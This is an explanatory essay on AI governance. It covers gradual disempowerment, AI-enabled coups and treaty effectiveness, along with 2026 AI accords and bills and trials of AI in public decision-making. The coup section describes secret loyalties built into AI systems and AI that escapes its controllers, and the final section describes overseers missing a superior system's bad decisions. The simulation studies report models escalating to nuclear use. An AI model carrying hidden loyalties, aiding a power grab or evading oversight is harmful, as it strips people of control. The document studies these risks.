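The main sociological reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. They describe a society moving towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people organise, resist and change their minds. Expectations can also alter events. A bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Widespread fear of losing power to AI could similarly start a movement that prevents that loss.

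Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that money on influencing voters and governments. Resistance also becomes harder over time, because a strike has little force if the employer can run the factory without the strikers. The objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, while people still have economic and political leverage. Even then it is not entirely reassuring, because Jedlička expects that the approach of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

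It is also hard to tell disempowerment from useful delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to AI is not inherently disempowering. Much depends on whether it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgments that do not reflect their values. Someone who lets an AI system fill in their tax return may have more control over their life because they have more time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That share would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could still take the decisions back.

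### Seizing power with obedient AI

A small group might deliberately take the power that people would lose by accident under gradual disempowerment. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators need other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse an illegal order. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would need far fewer people.

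Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

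Better alignment could make the first danger worse, because a military robot that arrests legislators on a president's orders is doing what its user intends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes this kind of change as a trade-off in which a government gains control at the people's expense. It adds that several parties can lose control at once. For example, a leader who seized power with AI systems he did not understand might later be unable to control them.

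Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. They also propose auditing systems for secret loyalties and having several independent bodies share access to the most powerful ones. These measures would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide when they disobey orders. However, someone would have to decide which orders the systems should refuse, and people often dispute who the lawful government is during a coup.

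Protecting against coups can also conflict with protecting against black balls. Bostrom's general solution requires strong central powers of surveillance and enforcement, which a coup plotter would most want to capture. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the surveillance system, but leaves open how likely this is to work.

### How much depends on whether AI is hard to align

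All four theories suggest that aligned AI would not be enough. One objection is that institutional failures matter most when AI is also hard to align, so alignment may still be the more important problem. The race game partly supports this objection. Its payoff of 2 when both developers race is based on the assumption that haste does harm. If developers could align their systems quickly and cheaply, two racers might both produce safe AI sooner. If that payoff rose to 3.5, both developers would do better by racing than by pacing, and they would no longer need a bargain. Aligned AI could also help inspectors detect cheating sooner, which would make pacing easier to sustain where it was still needed.

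The objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which can happen while every system does what its user asks. It is weakest against coups, because plotters would have more to fear from AI systems they could not trust than from obedient ones. Easy alignment could therefore reduce the danger from races while increasing the danger from coups.

Good institutions might not make alignment unnecessary either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and an AI with interests of its own. Institutions can protect the weaker side by making conflict costly for the stronger one, but in the model this is enough only while

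AI's dependence on humans + cost of conflict to the AI > share humans need

Suppose humans need a share of 30, the AI's dependence on them is worth 20, and the AI would lose 15 in a conflict. The total is 35, so humans are safe. If the dependence falls to 5 while the loss from conflict stays the same, the total drops to 20 and humans are no longer safe. Laws would protect humans after they had lost their leverage, but only if someone or something could enforce those laws against the AI. If the enforcer were another AI system, humans would depend on that system's alignment instead.

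## The record of human institutions on shared dangers

The broadest evidence on how well institutions have handled shared problems comes from studies of treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. It pooled the results of 82 of them, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

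Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty, including an increase in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was associated with a fall in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face little punishment for breaking them.

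Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a government gains g by breaking a treaty, has a chance c of getting caught, and loses s if that happens. Cheating pays whenever

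g > c × s

Oversight and transparency raise c, the chance that cheating is detected. If the gain from cheating (g) is 100 and the penalty (s) is 200, raising c from 30% to 60% raises the expected penalty from 60 to 120, which is more than the gain. If s is zero, even certain detection does not deter cheating. In the race game, inspections could sustain the bargain between AI developers only because each developer could retaliate once it knew the other had cheated.

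Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. A likely reason is that members can punish a member that cheats by raising tariffs against it. Climate agreements differ because a country cannot withhold the benefits of a cooler climate from a neighbour that keeps burning coal.

Agreements among a handful of countries also tended to do better than those with hundreds of parties, and treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after they came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the attention and contact that negotiations bring may matter more than the resulting law.

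### How far to trust the treaty data

The finding of no significant effect is weaker than it sounds. To compare outcomes as different as vaccination rates and trade, the researchers converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly the effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, would score 4. One that cut it by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points, would score only 1.5, too low to count as significant. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may have had benefits that nobody has studied rigorously enough to detect.

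The link with enforcement may also arise partly because governments that already intend to comply have less to fear from sanctions, and so agree to them more readily. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and not a random one, because researchers study treaties that interest them and have usable data.

The review seems to have no direct published reply, but research on individual treaties gives some reason for caution. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that findings about human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the statistical method. It cites an analysis in which joining the Convention had a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination and no significant effect on another vaccine. The pooled study, by contrast, found harm, though it measured different outcomes. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral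 environmental agreements*, reviewed 147 articles and concluded that successful agreements need other tools besides rules.

### Five dangers compared

An average over 53 treaties hides what made particular ones work. The table asks the same questions about five well-known dangers.

| Danger | Could others check? | Who paid? | Enforcement | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Mostly, because few firms made the gases and air samples reveal large emissions | Producers, users and a fund from richer countries | Trade limits on countries outside the treaty | Nearly all controlled substances phased out |
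| Smallpox | Yes, because the rash is easy to see | Affected countries and foreign donors | Little between states | Eradicated |
| Climate change | Mostly, for fossil fuels | People now, largely for the benefit of others later | No penalty for missing a Paris target | Emissions up since 1990, but projected warming down |
| Pandemics | Poorly, because states can hide early outbreaks | Countries that report an outbreak lose trade and travel | Almost none | Fast vaccines, millions of deaths |
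| Nuclear weapons | Partly, by satellite and inspection | States that give up or limit weapons | Sanctions and the threat of retaliation | No nuclear war, several near-accidents |

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, came 13 years after chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Members restricted trade in these gases with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost trade, as it would by staying out of a trade treaty.

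They also had an unusually easy problem, because the main producers could profit from selling substitutes. Governments moved more slowly on methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry growers found hard to replace. After 2012, emissions of one banned gas began to rise again, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after they published the finding, so detection can sometimes work without a formal sanction.

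Smallpox was also a favourable target, because the virus had no animal host and a single dose of a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization's campaign during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The Soviet Union donated vaccine to this campaign, whose results other countries could see, while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. It continued the weapons work after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system to detect violations.

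Climate change is harder, because a country bears the whole cost of its own cuts and gets only a small part of the benefit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries must set targets and take steps towards them, but they face no penalty for falling short. The United States left the agreement in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. Still, the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from an estimate of 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Cheap solar power accounts for some of that improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much the agreement contributed.

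Other environmental talks have produced less. Negotiations on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* cites the collapse as an example of "institutional paralysis", researchers Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater's term for a state in which many meetings and decisions have little effect on the world.

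Pandemic rules can also punish honesty, because a government that promptly reports a dangerous outbreak may face travel bans that it might have avoided for a few weeks by concealing it. During COVID-19, companies and governments developed vaccines within a year, but rich countries bought most of the early doses. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the details of sharing virus samples and vaccines to a later annex. Hoffman had argued in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that countries serious about the pandemic and plastics treaties should press for enforcement in both. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* shares his doubts about treaties without enforcement but still considers a vaccine agreement essential.

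### What years without a disaster can prove

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to judge. No country has used one in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought a large war, although India and Pakistan fought a limited one in 1999. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not. But New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

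Several accidents and false alarms also nearly caused disaster. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1979 a training programme caused American warning computers to display a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

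The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is p in every year. The chance of none in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb is

(1 − p)⁷⁷

This is 46% if p is 1%, and 93% if p is 0.1%. The peaceful record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Yet the chance of war over the next hundred years is 63% if p is 1%, and 10% if p is 0.1%. Near-accidents add some information, but each could be evidence of luck or of safeguards that worked. Petrov was one safeguard, and his superiors might have been another.

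Averted disasters cause the opposite difficulty, because people may conclude that there was never much danger. Scientists can simulate what would have happened to the ozone layer otherwise. A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if production of ozone-depleting gases had kept growing. No comparable model can simulate the Cold War without arms control, so it is much harder to know how much the treaties helped.

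Full compliance with a treaty can also be misleading about its effect, because governments may have promised only what they already meant to do. This matters for AI because companies helped to choose many of the commitments made in 2026.

### Promises and accords on AI

Anthropic had voluntarily pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge before the year's main incidents, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race game would predict this change, since a developer that slows down alone gets the worst payoff. Anthropic still paused some tests and training later in the year.

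In July the European Union also postponed binding rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, by 12 to 16 months. Most of these rules address harm to individuals, not loss of control over the most capable models, so the delay is limited evidence about how Europe would handle a larger danger.

After the summer's incidents, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. In late September, they and the leaders of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them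 (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines added to the accord in December. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to tell whether its standards are good, because the standards are internal.

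In the earlier calculation, auditors raise c, while the accord leaves s close to zero, though perhaps not exactly zero. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that breaks a public promise could therefore face an investigation, even though the accord has no penalty of its own.

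### The United States and China

Talks between the United States and China involve very few parties, a feature that Hoffman and colleagues associate with success. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to share ways of testing models before release.

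A channel between the US and China could be useful even without enforcement. If one country's AI agent accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

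Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither version includes a way for one army to check what the other's weapons do. During the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

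Computer chips may be easier to monitor than weapons software because they are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and training a leading model takes large numbers of them. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, Miotti wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home and use Western control over chips to verify that nobody else builds it.

The record on chips so far is not encouraging, and it shows that a government can have the power to count something without counting it carefully. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The department's agents spent months investigating a Singapore company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went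 to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It restricted the company only in November, after newspapers had reported the affair. That month it also moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

### Bills with penalties

Several proposed laws would attach real consequences to breaking the rules.

| Measure | Who would check? | What could happen to a violator? | Status in early December 2026 |
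|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal teams, external auditors and board committees | No penalty in the accord | In force, voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block a release; developers could be liable for harm | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations and a regulator | No approval, so no release | Introduced in the Senate |
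| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations | In committee |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Unlike a company's pledge, such a limit could also bind competitors. But apart from emergency powers to halt development, most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

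The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further by permanently prohibiting superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a new department has set safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

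Inspectors could estimate training compute, but the permanent ban depends on a vaguer test of whether a system surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in Britain in September, and Miotti reports that more than 70 parliamentarians have urged the prime minister to adopt it.

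Politics is now a larger obstacle than drafting. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with everyone present, so even a united Democratic party would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. States have moved faster, and Illinois has an AI audit law, but a state cannot make an agreement with China.

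It is too early to call this a failure. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about the ozone layer to a treaty, and the White House accord was about two months old when its first deadlines were set. Whether institutions can safely be that slow depends on how fast AI develops. Eighteen months would be quick for most treaties, but Hashim and colleagues call it "a very, very long wait" for AI.

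### Whether a poor record favours a different ruler

The choice of examples can make institutions look good (ozone, smallpox, the absence of nuclear war) or bad (climate change, plastics, bioweapons). The pooled treaty data reduce this problem but don't remove it, and they cover only treaties. National laws may work better because courts and police can enforce them.

The evidence gives some support to the claim that human institutions manage shared dangers poorly. Governments have often failed when cheating was hard to detect or went unpunished, and most of the arrangements for AI in 2026 had one or both of these weaknesses. But even a very poor record would not show that a superintelligence would govern better, because no superintelligence has ever governed anything.

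People have known for decades roughly what they needed to do about climate change, but no authority could make countries do it. Governments could ignore the advice of a superintelligence that lacked this power, as they have ignored their own scientists' advice. If a superintelligence had the power and succeeded, much of the success might come from the power, and a human institution with the same power might have succeeded too.

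More intelligent AI could still help without governing anyone. The ozone treaty worked partly because chemists found affordable substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and an AI system could make other dangers easier to deal with by inventing cheaper clean energy or ways to develop vaccines faster.

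## Trials of AI in public decision-making

AI systems have also begun to take part in collective decisions. In experiments, they have written statements for groups to agree on, designed rules for sharing money and commanded simulated countries. In Wisconsin, a judge consulted a computer-generated risk score before sending a man to prison, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. These cases differ most in how much power the system had.

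### Statements that groups can agree on

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Across their experiments, 5,734 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. Each person first wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted several statements that the group might support, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose one statement, the members criticised that statement, and the system wrote a new version.

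The system picked a winner using a voting rule that favours a statement able to beat every rival head to head. Suppose two people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. If only first choices count, B comes last with one vote. But head to head, B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The voting rule can therefore determine what the group appears to agree on.

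Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants who were offered a bonus for writing popular statements, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional mediator. The system did not check whether anyone's claims were true.

The models in that study are several generations old, but local governments have since tried similar tools. In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people proposed ideas or voted on them online, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised the results. Participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical of the county, and officials were free to ignore the results.

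Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think that such tools should stay advisory and not be used to make binding decisions. They compare the AI's statement to a compass, which can suggest a direction but shouldn't fix the route. They argue that a group has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. An opinion poll, a citizens' assembly and an AI summary can each give a reasonable picture of what people want, and the pictures may differ.

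### Rules designed by machine

Raphael Koster and colleagues, also at DeepMind, gave an AI system more influence in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Their system designed a rule for sharing money, and thousands of people played an online game in which they could vote for it. They played in groups of four, and some players started with more coins than others. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the group.

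Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and contribute both. The pot grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An egalitarian rule gives everyone 4.4. A libertarian rule returns each contribution with its growth, so the rich player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. A third rule divides the pot in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others get about 5 each.

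Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then had the AI system search for a rule that the imitations would vote for. It found one that resembled the third rule but gave very little to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins. Real players tried this rule and a rival, then voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules above and was also more popular than human referees who tried to win votes.

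Winning votes is a risky goal, however, because three poor players can outvote a rich one no matter how much they decide to take. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say their results do not support government by AI.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025) applied a similar method to a game in which an AI system lent out a shared resource and players chose how much to return. The system learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who kept too much. It produced a larger and more equal surplus than the standard rules did. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the AI system.

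Tax policy is much closer to the work of a government, but here the taxpayers were simulated too. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built a small world in which AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. An AI planner set the tax rates while the agents learned how to respond. In one version the planner tried to maximise

welfare = equality × productivity

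where equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy that produces 100 with an equality of 0.5 scores 50, while one that produces 80 with an equality of 0.7 scores 56, so the planner would choose the poorer and more equal economy.

In an economy simple enough for economists to have worked out the best tax, the planner found the same one. In the more complicated world, its taxes did substantially better than the alternatives, including a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some agents learned to dodge tax by alternating between years of high and low income. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, used language models as both the planner and up to 100 workers, whose backgrounds were based on American census data. The planner again improved on Saez's formula. It is unknown whether real workers would respond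 as the simulated ones did, and how well a tax system works depends heavily on their response.

### Language models that share a fishery

The AI systems in those studies made rules for others, but *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, tested whether language models could govern themselves. Five agents shared a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and talked to one another, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent caught 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grew back to 100. If each caught 15, the remaining 25 grew only to 50, too few for the same catch again.

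Most models emptied the lake of fish within the year. Across the fishery and two similar problems, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and worse when they could not talk to each other.

A later replication by Pedro Curvo and colleagues (2025) found that large models could cooperate without the extra prompt, while small ones could not, and that a strong model could get weaker ones to cooperate. But more reasoning doesn't always help. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group that could punish free riders and one that could not. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models had trouble cooperating, while some models without reasoning training kept cooperation high. Skill at working out one's own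 best move may make a shared resource harder to protect, as in the race between AI developers.

These trials are too simple to show that AI systems lack the abilities that Ostrom found in farming and fishing communities. People in those communities knew their neighbours and had years to revise their rules, whereas the agents had twelve simulated months. Developers have also released much more capable models since the trials.

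### Language models in command of armies

Kokotajlo suggested that countries on the brink of war might need to put AI systems in charge of diplomacy and strategy. Simulations of international crises are the closest available test of that idea, and their results are not encouraging.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported an early trial in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, eight imaginary countries, all controlled by copies of the same model, chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

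Newer models reason about such crises in more detail but have not become reliably peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made an opponent back down, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have been a poor guide to how it behaved under one.

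Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and a scenario built around a nuclear crisis may invite nuclear threats. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared older models with national security experts. The two groups responded to an imaginary crisis between the United States and China in broadly similar ways but differed on many specific actions. A model may also behave differently if it treats the threat to lives as real. Still, these studies provide little evidence that AI systems can calm a crisis, and anyone who wants them to run diplomacy in a real one would need that evidence.

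### A risk score in court

American courts had to consider the difference between a program advising a judge and a program making the decision well before language models. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, using their criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report in which COMPAS rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge how it had weighed the facts about him.

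In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges about the scores' weaknesses, including the secrecy of how they are calculated and doubts about their accuracy for minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

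This boundary is clear in principle but hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody can verify that. A judge who always agrees with the score can still write down other reasons, much as Kokotajlo's child king can sign whatever his vizier puts in front of him.

The score was also less accurate than its official use might suggest. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) compared it with the guesses of people recruited online, who saw only a short description of each defendant. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the pooled guesses about 67%. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

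The two sides in the dispute over fairness used different measures, so a more accurate program would not have settled it. *Machine Bias* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

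Both statements can be true, as an example with two groups of 100 people shows. In each group, 60% of those rated high risk reoffend, and 30% of those rated low risk do. The program rates 60 people in the first group as high risk, and 24 of them do not reoffend. Another 28 people rated low risk do not reoffend either, so the program wrongly labels 24 of the 52 people who do not reoffend, or 46%. In the second group it rates only 30 people as high risk, and it wrongly labels 12 of the 61 who do not reoffend, or 20%. The score means the same thing in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high risk if they are in the first group. Predicting who will reoffend does not settle which kind of fairness matters more, so someone has to decide.

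### Albania's AI minister

On paper, Diella has more power than any other system described here. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use Albania's online public services. On 11 September that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister and make public tenders completely free of corruption. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), its main task would be to assess every bid independently.

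A year later, Diella had probably not assessed any public tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) cites an investigation in which the reporting network BIRN could not establish what Diella did in tenders. The head of Albania's procurement agency told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called it a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

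Diella still mainly helps citizens. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) describes a government video from November 2026 in which the avatar claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents issued. These figures would be respectable for a help desk, but they aren't evidence about corruption.

Prosecutors are investigating the government agency that built and runs Diella for corruption. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), and have frozen more than €40 million in assets. The investigation was still open in August, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. The case still weakens Rama's argument that a machine is safe from corruption because nobody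 can bribe it, since someone could try to influence its decisions by bribing the people who maintain it.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mention the virtual minister, Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request, and the court published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court considers Diella a software platform without legal personality and not a member of the cabinet. The court added that technology cannot create, transfer or replace powers that the constitution gives to officials, and that institutions must keep it under human oversight and be able to suspend it. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the official in charge remains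 legally responsible for whatever Diella does.

The government won the case largely because the court found that Diella does not hold the office Rama had announced. The ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the court dismissed the request because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down.

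Rama's plans have become more modest. On 17 November he announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that the process would be "manually auditable" and, contrary to what the government had first said, would not be "closed off on Diella’s screen". AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. These tasks are useful and might reduce corruption, for example by flagging a contract that only one company could win. But they are advisory, so Albania's experience cannot yet show how well an AI system decides tenders.

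### How far the results extend to a superintelligent ruler

Experiments with real people support the claim that AI can help a small group find a statement that most of its members accept, and that it can design rules that people choose over familiar alternatives. Both results came from systems much weaker than today's, so current models could probably do more.

In all these trials, people chose the system's goal beforehand, such as winning votes or raising equality multiplied by productivity. A superintelligence that governed would have to decide how much equality is worth, and whether to pursue a different goal, such as liberty or the interests of people not yet born. The stakes in the trials were also low. Koster's players could lose a small bonus, and researchers could restart a simulated economy that collapsed. Simulated citizens also cannot emigrate, go on strike or elect someone else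 unless a researcher has allowed for it.

The people running these trials could also check the results. They could count the votes and the fish, and Wisconsin's judges could compare a score with the defendant's record. Checking would be much harder if the system understood its decisions far better than its overseers did. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 decisions are bad. Overseers who recognise 90% of bad decisions will find 45, while those who recognise only 10% will find 5, so the system will look nine times safer to the second group. A long record of apparent success could therefore mean either that the system governs well or that its overseers miss most of its bad decisions.

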